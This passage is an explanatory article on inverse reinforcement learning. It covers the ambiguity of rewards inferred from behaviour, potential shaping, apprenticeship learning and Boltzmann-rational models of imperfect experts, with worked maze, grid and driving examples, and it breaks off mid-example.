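# Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reward Learning: Recovering an Agent's Objective from Its Behaviour

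## Inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The record is a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of the situations the agent faced and the actions it took. IRL is a form of reward learning, which also uses other evidence, such as people's judgements about which of two recordings is better.

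Suppose an observer has a hundred recordings of someone playing a maze game. The player steers a figure past a roaming ghost, picks up coins and sometimes leaves through a door. The recordings show the maze and the joystick but not the score, and the observer doesn't know the rules. The game may award points for coins, or it may award them for every second the figure stays alive, with the coins lying along the safe corridors. Most of the footage fits both explanations. The useful moments are those where a coin is right beside the ghost and the player either goes for it or turns back. Even then, the observer needs to know how the ghost moves and whether it is deadly, because turning back from a harmless ghost suggests a different objective.

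### States, actions and rewards

The usual way to write this down is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In the last two rows of the table, play stops at the first coin, which keeps the arithmetic short. At one fork in the maze, a left turn picks up a coin immediately and a right turn reaches a coin two moves later.

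| Term | Meaning | In the maze game |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation that affects what happens next | The positions of the figure, the ghost and the remaining coins |
| Action | A choice open to the agent | Push the joystick left |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the current state and action | At a junction the ghost takes either branch with probability one half |
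| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | At the fork, go left nine times in ten |
| Reward function | A function that scores each state or transition | 10 for a coin, −100 for a lost life |
| Discount factor (γ) | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay | With γ = 0.9, a coin two moves away counts as 8.1 |
| Return | The discounted sum of rewards along a sequence | A coin now and another two moves later: 10 + 8.1 = 18.1 |
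| Value | The expected return from a state under a policy | At the fork: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 9.81 |
| Advantage | How much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice | Left: 10 − 9.81 = +0.19. Right: 8.1 − 9.81 = −1.71 |

Q is the expected return from taking a particular action and following the policy afterwards. At the fork, Q is 10 for left and 8.1 for right. The advantage of an action is its Q minus the value of the state.

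In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the agent learns how to act. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates Q, the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. After every move, it adjusts its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted Q of the best action in the next state. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and the adjustments shrink at the right pace, the estimates converge to the true values, and the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q. This works well when the reward is easy to state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an easy case (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and scrambling an egg as a hard one.

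*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward function. Many methods guess a reward, work out how an agent would act if it pursued that reward well, compare the result with the demonstrations, then revise the guess and repeat. Each repetition involves solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, so IRL takes a lot of computation. This process is also not guaranteed to produce a single answer, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

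### Copying, training and explaining

People turn to demonstrations for three different purposes, and the literature often runs them together.

One approach is to copy the behaviour. Imitation learning (also called behavioural cloning) treats the recordings as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the player's action as the label, and fits a policy to them directly. It uses no reward function and does not assume that the player was skilled or had a goal. Its main weakness is drift, in which small errors lead the policy into states the player never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Stanford's *Imitation Learning* lecture notes describe a repair in which the policy acts for a while, the player says what they would have done at each step, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data.

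Another purpose is to get a reward that can train a new agent. Driving is the stock example because, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drivers trade off speed, distance and comfort in proportions that are hard to write down. Arora and Doshi cite a remote-controlled helicopter that learned aerobatics this way. IRL extracted an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and reinforcement learning then used those preferences to train the helicopter. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

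The remaining purpose is to explain behaviour by finding out what the observed agent wants. For example, a health economist may want to know how physicians weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguished this from apprenticeship learning, which means learning a task from an expert, and gave a separate algorithm for each.

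Only explanation needs the correct reward. Imitation doesn't use a reward, and training can use a substitute if it leads to the right play. Doubling every number in the maze game's scoring rule, for example, wouldn't change the best way to play. Abbeel and Ng proved a stronger point about their own algorithm. It produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is a success for the apprentice. But an observer may want to know whether the player avoids the ghost because she fears for her life or because it tends to block the way to the coins. If both explanations produce the same moves, the observer can't learn which is correct this way.

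### When the environment changes

Copying behaviour without inferring the reward behind it works only while the new agent stays in the old environment. Suppose the game's designers reprogram the ghost to patrol the left-hand corridor. A copied policy still turns left at the fork nine times in ten. An agent that has the real scoring rule can train again in the altered maze, learn that it now tends to lose a life by turning left, and go right. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the argument that even a slight change in how the world responds can ruin a policy, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to new states.

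The argument depends on having the right reward, though, and a good fit to the recordings doesn't guarantee that. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the player chose it. A Boltzmann-rational agent trained on this reward chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's Q, and the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. If every later state has value zero, Q equals the reward, so the exponentials are the player's own probabilities. These add up to 1, so the present state has value zero as well. Zero value everywhere is therefore a consistent solution, and with it the agent reproduces the player exactly.

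That calculation did not use the transition probabilities. An agent retrained with the ghost in the left-hand corridor, or anywhere else, still turns left nine times in ten, because the supposed reward is only a copy of the player's habits.

This failure also occurs in less contrived settings. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while a reward recovered by a method designed to separate goals from dynamics let the ant learn a new, crawling gait. Rawat and Rust similarly warn that a reward learned from city traffic may encode facts specific to that setting, so a self-driving car trained on it may do badly on country roads.

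Some evidence also supports the argument. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which researchers estimated preferences from a control group only and accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour. This is a harder test than predicting behaviour under unchanged conditions. However, an agent with a correct reward can still behave badly if it trains against a poor model of its new surroundings.

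### Economics and control theory before 1998

Economists worked on this problem long before anyone called it IRL. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to read preferences off purchases: a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another has revealed that she prefers it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats this tradition as a form of IRL, and builds on a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The data are N shopping trips, each with a list of prices pₖ and a basket xₖ. Some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good explains all the trips if and only if there are numbers uₖ and λₖ, with every λₖ positive, such that for every pair of trips k and s

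uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ)

Here uₖ is the utility of the kth basket and λₖ is what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper on that trip. A linear program either finds such numbers, and with them a utility function, or shows that none exist. For example, suppose a shopper buys five pears when pears cost $2 and apples $1, then five apples the next week, when the prices have swapped. Each time she could have bought the other basket for half the money, so no stable preference for more fruit over less can explain both trips.

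Krishnamurthy's application is to radar, with a drone's manoeuvres treated as prices and an adversary's radar settings as purchases. The analyst first tests whether the radar is optimising anything, then infers what. Classical IRL assumes without testing that some reward lies behind the behaviour. It is also passive, whereas the drone can choose manoeuvres that draw out informative responses. These seem like advantages, but they come from a setting of repeated one-off choices under a budget, while the maze player's moves have consequences many steps later.

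Control engineers studied the sequential version of this problem in the 1960s. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints on a system, and looked for the criteria that would lead to that policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with a single control variable, a fixed linear control law and a quadratic loss. He proved that a stable control law is optimal for some loss of this kind exactly when the return difference has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency. The return difference is the difference between a signal sent into the feedback loop and what comes back after one trip round, relative to the original signal. Like Afriat's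 theorem, Kalman's condition is partly a test of whether any objective of the assumed kind exists, since some stable controllers fail it.

Neither result copes well with people, who do different things in what looks like the same situation. An optimal policy in an MDP generally picks one action per state, so a single deviation would refute it. John Rust dealt with this in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, an approach that economists call dynamic discrete choice. Rust's model adds to the value of each action a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The maze player might hear the ghost coming, say, while the recordings have no sound. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of action a in state s has a simple form:

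π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ sets the size of the shocks. This is Boltzmann-rational choice again. At the fork, where the Q values are 10 for left and 8.1 for right, the agent turns left 87% of the time if σ = 1 but only 59% of the time if σ = 5. An occasional right turn no longer rules out a reward that favours left, and the observer can look for the reward that makes the whole set of recordings most probable.

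Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. One motive was scientific, because nobody can look up the reward function of an animal or a person. The paper cites studies of foraging bees, birdsong and the point at which a trotting horse breaks into a gallop. The other motives were apprenticeship and cases where an analyst knows which factors matter to someone but not how much weight each carries. Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) kept both the scientific and the practical aims.

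### One model, two readings

Rawat and Rust describe the economic and machine-learning lines as independent in origin, which is broadly fair, although Russell cites a paper by Rust. By 2026 the two lines had arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The version of IRL closest to Rust's model gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, measured by the entropy of its policy, −Σ π log π, and has no hidden shocks.

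Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks have mean zero and the scales match. With Gumbel shocks, the exponential formula above gives the probability that a given action is best, and the expected value of the best action is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q). With an entropy bonus, the agent chooses the action probabilities that maximise average Q plus entropy, which leads to the same formula for the probabilities and the same logarithm for the value. Both models therefore have the same equation linking Q in one state to values in the next, and that equation has a unique solution. They predict the same recordings with the same frequencies, so an observer can't tell from any amount of footage whether the maze player varies her moves because of things the observer can't see or because she likes to vary them.

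This hardly matters for training an agent, but it does matter for explaining behaviour. Here Rawat and Rust side with the economists, because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. The two fields also have different goals. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of changes that have not happened yet. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Machine-learning researchers mostly want an agent that can drive or fly, so they have focused on methods that scale to huge state spaces, often by learning from observed transitions without an explicit model of the environment.

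Those methods assume that the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do are correct. Rawat and Rust mention professional tennis servers as a case where this seems false. The reward is known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so researchers could infer the servers' beliefs from their behaviour, and they found those beliefs to be distorted. If the reward had been unknown, the same poor serves might have been mistaken for evidence of unusual preferences. Rawat and Rust add that no human can now beat the best chess programs, which shows that people are not perfect optimisers even when the goal is clear. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents who optimise imperfectly.

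## The first algorithms and the discovery that many rewards fit, 1998–2004

The first IRL algorithms, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards would make the agent's policy optimal. There are infinitely many, and some are absurd, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. All three of their algorithms therefore needed a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards.

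### A condition for rewards that fit

An example is a game with three squares in a row: A, B and the goal G. The agent can move forward one square or stay where it is, and once it reaches G it stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An observer sees the agent move forward from A and from B, and wants to know what rewards would explain this.

In Ng and Russell's set-up, rewards belong to states. The unknown reward R is therefore a list of three numbers, and the agent collects R(A), R(B) or R(G) for each step it spends in the corresponding square. The label a1 denotes whichever action the expert takes in each state. The matrix P_a1 holds the transition probabilities under that action, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and P_a is the same kind of matrix for another action a. The value of following the expert is the immediate reward plus the discounted value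 of the next state, V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix.

The agent receives R(s) whichever action it takes in state s, so only the next states matter in choosing between actions. The expert's action is optimal if P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, which becomes

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

In words, the expert's action in every state must lead to next states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy from then on. A reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it satisfies this inequality.

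In the three-square game, V(G) = 10R(G), V(B) = R(B) + 9R(G) and V(A) = R(A) + 0.9R(B) + 8.1R(G). Comparing "forward" with "stay" leaves two requirements:

- From B: R(G) ≥ R(B)
- From A: 0.1R(B) + 0.9R(G) ≥ R(A)

A reward of 1 in G and 0 elsewhere passes, and so does a reward of 5 in every square. A reward of −1 in A and B and 0 in G also passes, and it describes an agent that dislikes A and B and is indifferent to G. Another that passes is 0.8 in A, 0 in B and 1 in G, which describes an agent that gives up a pleasant square for a slightly better one.

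### Choosing one reward with a linear program

To pick a single answer, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the expert's choices look clearly better than the alternatives. For each state, they measured the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and added up the gaps. Since anyone could widen the gaps by multiplying all the rewards, they also capped the size of each reward at some R_max. Finally, they subtracted a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this penalty as a preference for simple rewards that are zero in most states. The full problem is to maximise

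Σₛ minₐ [(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

over all rewards that satisfy the condition and the cap, where the minimum runs over the actions other than a1.

Juneja (2020), reviewing the paper as a student, wondered how this could be a linear program when it has a minimum inside a maximum. The standard trick adds a variable for each state, requires it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximises the sum of these variables. At the best solution, each variable equals its state's smallest gap. A similar trick deals with the absolute values. All the expressions are then linear, and a computer can solve large problems of this kind quickly.

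With R_max = 1, the gaps in the three-square game add up to 1.9R(G) − 0.9R(B) − R(A). The best reward then depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 0.9 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert behaves identically in every row, so its behaviour provides no evidence for one row over another. Whether the agent dislikes A and B or doesn't mind them depends entirely on a number the analyst chose. Choosing that number is a reasonable way to get a usable reward.

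The other two algorithms handle harder cases. One is for problems with infinitely many states, where the observer can't list a reward for each state. Ng and Russell instead wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions of a state, and checked the condition at a sample of states. The other is for an observer who has only recordings of the expert, not the whole policy. It starts from a random policy and estimates how much of each feature the expert and the random policy accumulate. A linear program then finds weights that favour the expert, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights. That policy is added to the comparison for the next round.

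Ng and Russell ran one experiment for each algorithm. The first used a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The second used the mountain-car problem, where a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of a hill. They described the reward with 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third used a continuous version of the grid, with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. Shaz-5 later reimplemented all three in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a close match to the true reward in the grid, the right general structure for the mountain car and "reasonable solutions" in the continuous grid.

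These results are encouraging, but the problems were easy. The demonstrators were optimal, and in the two grids the true reward is zero almost everywhere, which is the kind of reward the penalty favours. An agent with many small likes and dislikes would be a much harder case. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, considers the algorithm for recordings neither very practical nor efficient, though an important first step.

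### Zeros, scales, constants and unseen choices

The simplest unhelpful reward is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero, so all policies are optimal, including the expert's. No demonstration can rule this reward out, because the condition requires only that the expert do at least as well as the alternatives. Requiring the expert to do strictly better would exclude it, but a tiny reward in G would still meet that stricter condition.

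The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, considers only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. Scale does affect how often a noisy expert makes mistakes.

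Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if play never ends, because a bonus of c per step adds the same c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, or 10c when γ = 0.9. If play can end, the agent can collect more of the bonus by making it last longer. For example, if the agent earns 1 for entering G and play then stops, a bonus of 0.2 per step gives an agent in B 1.2 for going forward but 2 for staying there forever. Any bonus above 1/9 makes staying the better choice. The mountain car is even more sensitive, since its reward is −1 per step without discounting. Adding 1 makes every step worth zero, so the car has no reason to climb, and adding 2 gives it a reason never to arrive. An observer therefore needs to know whether play ends at the goal or the recordings just stop there.

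Recordings also leave out most of what the agent could have done. *Goal completion*, a post about extending IRL, gives the example of a rocket pilot docking at a space station. The pilot loses 1 point for every turn before docking, 10 for accelerating by 2 units, which makes some passengers uncomfortable, and 1,000 for accelerating by 3 units, which kills some of them. A good pilot never accelerates that hard, so the recordings don't show how much worse it is to kill passengers than to make them uncomfortable. A new agent in a hurry would need to know this.

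The gaps are a bigger problem if the observer also has to learn the transition probabilities from the recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that if the recordings miss at least one state at every time step, under reasonable conditions the only rewards sure to fit have a trivial form. Many other rewards may fit, but the observer can't be certain of any without knowing what happens in the missing states.

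### Potential shaping

The remaining ambiguity comes from a practical trick called reward shaping. Programmers often give a learning agent extra rewards for progress, because it may take a long time to stumble on a distant goal. These extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the three-square game has a "back" button, entering G is worth 1 and ends play, and a programmer adds 0.5 for every move from A to B. Going straight to the goal from A now earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The agent learns to shuttle between A and B forever instead, because that earns 0.5 on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

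Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to extra rewards of the wrong form. The right form uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the programmer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This gives the agent a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and an equivalent penalty for moving back. If Φ is 0 in A and 5/9 in B, the move to B still earns 0.5. Moving back brings a penalty of 5/9 one step later, which γ = 0.9 discounts to 0.5, so a round trip gains nothing.

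The proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy takes only a few lines. Consider any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms add the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. If Φ is bounded, the final term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every sequence that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, whatever the agent does later, so the policy that was best before shaping is still best afterwards. If play ends at some state, the cancellation stops there, so Φ needs to be zero in that state.

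Shaping also lowers the value of each state s, and the Q-value of every action in it, by Φ(s), so the advantage of every action stays the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore behaves the same with or without shaping, and an observer can't tell the original reward from the shaped one by studying how often the agent makes each mistake.

Now take the three-square game with no "back" button and a single reward of 1 for entering G, where play ends. The agent earns 1 by going forward from B, so V(B) = 1. From A it gets there one step later, so V(A) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Nothing happens after G, so V(G) = 0. One allowable potential is the value function itself, Φ = V:

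| Move | Original reward | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Forward from B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

An agent with the shaped reward gets 0 if it always goes forward and less than 0 if it ever stays, so it still goes forward from both squares. But entering the goal now earns 0, the same as moving from A to B. Someone reading the shaped reward wouldn't find the goal of the game in it, because it gives only zeros for going forward and small penalties for staying.

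The numbers in the last column are the advantages under the original reward. In any game where Φ = V, the shaped reward of each action, averaged over the possible next states, equals its advantage, so optimal actions get 0 and mistakes get negative numbers. With such a reward, the agent can choose the best action at each moment without looking ahead, but the reward contains no separate record of what the agent was aiming for.

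*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general formula for the rewards that fit, which now go by the name of the feasible set. With discounting, every such reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − penalty(s, a)

where E is the average over next states, V can be any function of the state, and the penalty is zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for all others. In the three-square game, the observer is looking for four rewards, one for each row of the table. The formula replaces them with V(A), V(B) and the penalties for staying in A and in B, which are also four numbers. V(A) and V(B) can be anything. All the observer learns from watching the agent is that the two penalties are not negative.

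Later theorems describe what other kinds of evidence can add. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can efficiently estimate the set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour when there are very many states, even with strong simplifying assumptions.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is safe in general. Apart from positive scaling and added constants, any other change may alter the optimal policy, unless the programmer knows more about the environment. The theorem is useful for designing rewards, but it also means that when someone tries to infer a reward, a whole family of rewards, with one free number per state, will always fit equally well.

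Ng and Russell attached rewards to states alone, which rules out most shaped versions of a reward, because a shaping term depends on where a move leads. This helps only if the agent's real reward also depends only on the state.

Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards related by shaping can produce different behaviour when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the designer of the three-square game swaps the buttons, so that "stay" moves the agent and "forward" leaves it in place. If the observer recorded the shaped reward by button, pressing "forward" earns 0 and pressing "stay" earns a negative reward, so a new agent presses "forward" forever and never leaves A. If the observer recorded it by the squares at the start and end of each move, standing still is penalised and the agent goes to G. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers the reward recorded by squares in any environment, but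 it covers the reward recorded by button only while the buttons work as they did in the recordings.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Four years after Ng and Russell's paper, Abbeel and Ng avoided most of this trouble with an apprenticeship algorithm that aims to match the expert's performance rather than recover the expert's reward.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where each feature in the list φ(s) lies between 0 and 1. The observer knows the features but not the weights w. In the maze game, one feature might be 1 whenever the player picks up a coin, and another might be 1 whenever the ghost is in the next square. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. For example, a coin now and another two moves later give a coin total of 1.81, and at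 10 points per coin this is the return of 18.1 calculated earlier. In general,

expected return of π = w · μ(π)

The observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recordings, without knowing anything about w. The algorithm then searches for a policy that has the same totals:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
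3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the "inverse" part, and it closely resembles Ng and Russell's algorithm for recordings. It finds the plane that best separates the expert's point μ_E from the points of the apprentice's policies so far. This is the same calculation as in a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned "reward" as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the apprentice's attempts. The apprentice then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. Each failed attempt becomes another example to separate from the expert, until no weights separate them by more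 than ε.

The algorithm outputs a list of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the computer can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to μ_E. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* later showed how to turn such a mixture into one ordinary policy with the same expected return.

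The guarantee follows from one inequality. If the totals of the apprentice's policy are within ε of the expert's, then for any weights w with a length of at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for every allowed w, including the true weights, so the apprentice's return is within ε of the expert's under the true reward. For the same reason, the argument does not identify the true weights. An apprentice that matches the maze player's totals for coins and for time in safe corridors will score as well as she does, whichever of the two she cares about.

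Abbeel and Ng also proved that, for a fixed tolerance and discount factor, the algorithm stops within a number of rounds proportional to k log k. They showed that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) recordings are enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 19,000 recordings. That is a lot for a tolerance of 1 when no return can exceed 10, and their experiments needed far fewer.

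In one experiment, the agent moved around a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 blocks. About one block in ten carried a reward, and 30% of the agent's moves did not go in the intended direction. The apprentice approached the expert's performance after only a few recordings of the expert. A simple mimic, which copied the expert in cells that appeared in the recordings and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more. This comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the apprentice knew the transition probabilities and had one feature for each block, matching how the experimenters had assigned the rewards.

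### Five driving styles from two minutes each

The better-known experiment used a highway simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including some very dangerous ones. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection.

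| Style | Time in collision: demonstrator | Time in collision: apprentice | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
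| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The apprentice reproduced all five styles, and the weights on collisions have plausible signs. Abbeel and Ng say the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, but stress that their theory guarantees nothing about them. They couldn't check the apprentice's score against a true reward, because the demonstrator followed a description in words and no numerical reward existed.

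Some of the other weights show why this caution is necessary. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of +0.81, the left lane −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The instructions contained no preference between left and right, and the driver never entered either lane. Any sufficiently low weights for those two lanes would have produced the same driving. Someone who took these weights as her preferences would conclude, without evidence, that she disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left.

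The performance guarantee also depends on having the right features. *Goal completion* uses the rocket example again to show what happens when one is missing. Suppose the observer knows that time and docking matter but has no feature for hard acceleration. The algorithm can find one policy that accelerates hard and docks three turns sooner than the expert, and another that drifts forever. A mixture that follows the first policy with probability γ³ and the second otherwise has exactly the expert's totals for both known features. With γ = 0.9, the passengers have a 73% chance of enduring hard acceleration and a 27% chance of never arriving. Recording more flights doesn't help, since the mixture would still match. Abbeel and Ng proved that small errors in the features cause only small losses, but the error here is large because the missing feature matters ten times as much as a turn's delay.

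Finally, an apprentice that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's faults. If the maze player often runs into the ghost, the apprentice learns to run into it equally often. Syed and Schapire modified the method for cases where the observer knows in advance which features are good and which are bad. Their apprentice can outperform a poor expert because it looks for a policy that does better than the expert under every set of weights with the right signs.

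## Probabilistic models of imperfect experts, 2007–2010

Ng and Russell's condition requires every action the expert takes to be optimal, and people rarely manage that. Suppose a commuter takes route 1 on 80% of her trips and route 2 on the other 20%, in apparently identical conditions. If both choices are optimal, the two routes must be equally good. A split of 99 to 1 would lead to the same conclusion, so the inference makes no use of how often she takes each route, which is the best evidence of what she prefers. A single mistake can also distort the inference. If she misses a turning and drives round the block, the condition implies that the detour was as good for her as taking the turning.

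In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) described the same weakness in methods that look for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a clear margin. Often no such reward exists, because the expert makes mistakes or because the observer's model leaves out something the expert could see, such as a closed lane. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice can match an imperfect expert's feature totals, but only by mixing several policies. Many mixtures have the same totals, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

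### Boltzmann-rational choice

The solution was to let the expert make mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), which is the formula Rust derived from hidden shocks, with a temperature τ in place of the shock size σ. The agent almost always picks the best action when the temperature is near zero, and picks almost at random when it is very high. An action whose Q-value is τ below the best is about 2.7 times less likely than the best action, and one that is 5τ below is about 148 times less likely.

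For the commuter, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The formula says that this ratio equals exp((R₁ − R₂)/τ), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two routes. Taking logarithms gives

R₁ − R₂ = τ ln 4 ≈ 1.39τ

The observer therefore learns the gap only in units of the temperature. If τ equals one minute of driving, route 1 is better by 1.39 minutes, and the commuter is a careful driver with a mild preference. If τ equals ten minutes, route 1 is better by 13.9 minutes, and she is an erratic driver with a strong preference. Both commuters take route 1 on 80% of trips, so the observer can't distinguish them by recording more trips. The same is true of long sequences of choices, because multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

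Outside information can determine the temperature τ. Suppose the city introduces a $1 toll on route 1, and the commuter starts to split her trips evenly. The toll has cancelled the reward gap between the routes, so the gap was worth $1 and τ is 1/1.39 ≈ $0.72. Without such information, researchers usually set τ to 1 and compare rewards only with each other.

The formula describes random errors but not systematic ones, such as those of a driver who has always believed route 2 is longer than it is.

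### A probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used this model of choice to work out how probable each reward is, given the recordings. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if a particular reward is the true one. For each reward, they multiply the prior by the likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the behaviour.

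The likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the observed actions. Ramachandran and Amir write α for 1/τ and describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert's skill. They assume that the expert follows one fixed policy and isn't trying out bad actions to learn. Recordings of someone still learning the maze game would violate both assumptions.

Suppose an observer has watched ten of the commuter's trips, eight of them on route 1, and considers three possible gaps equally likely in advance:

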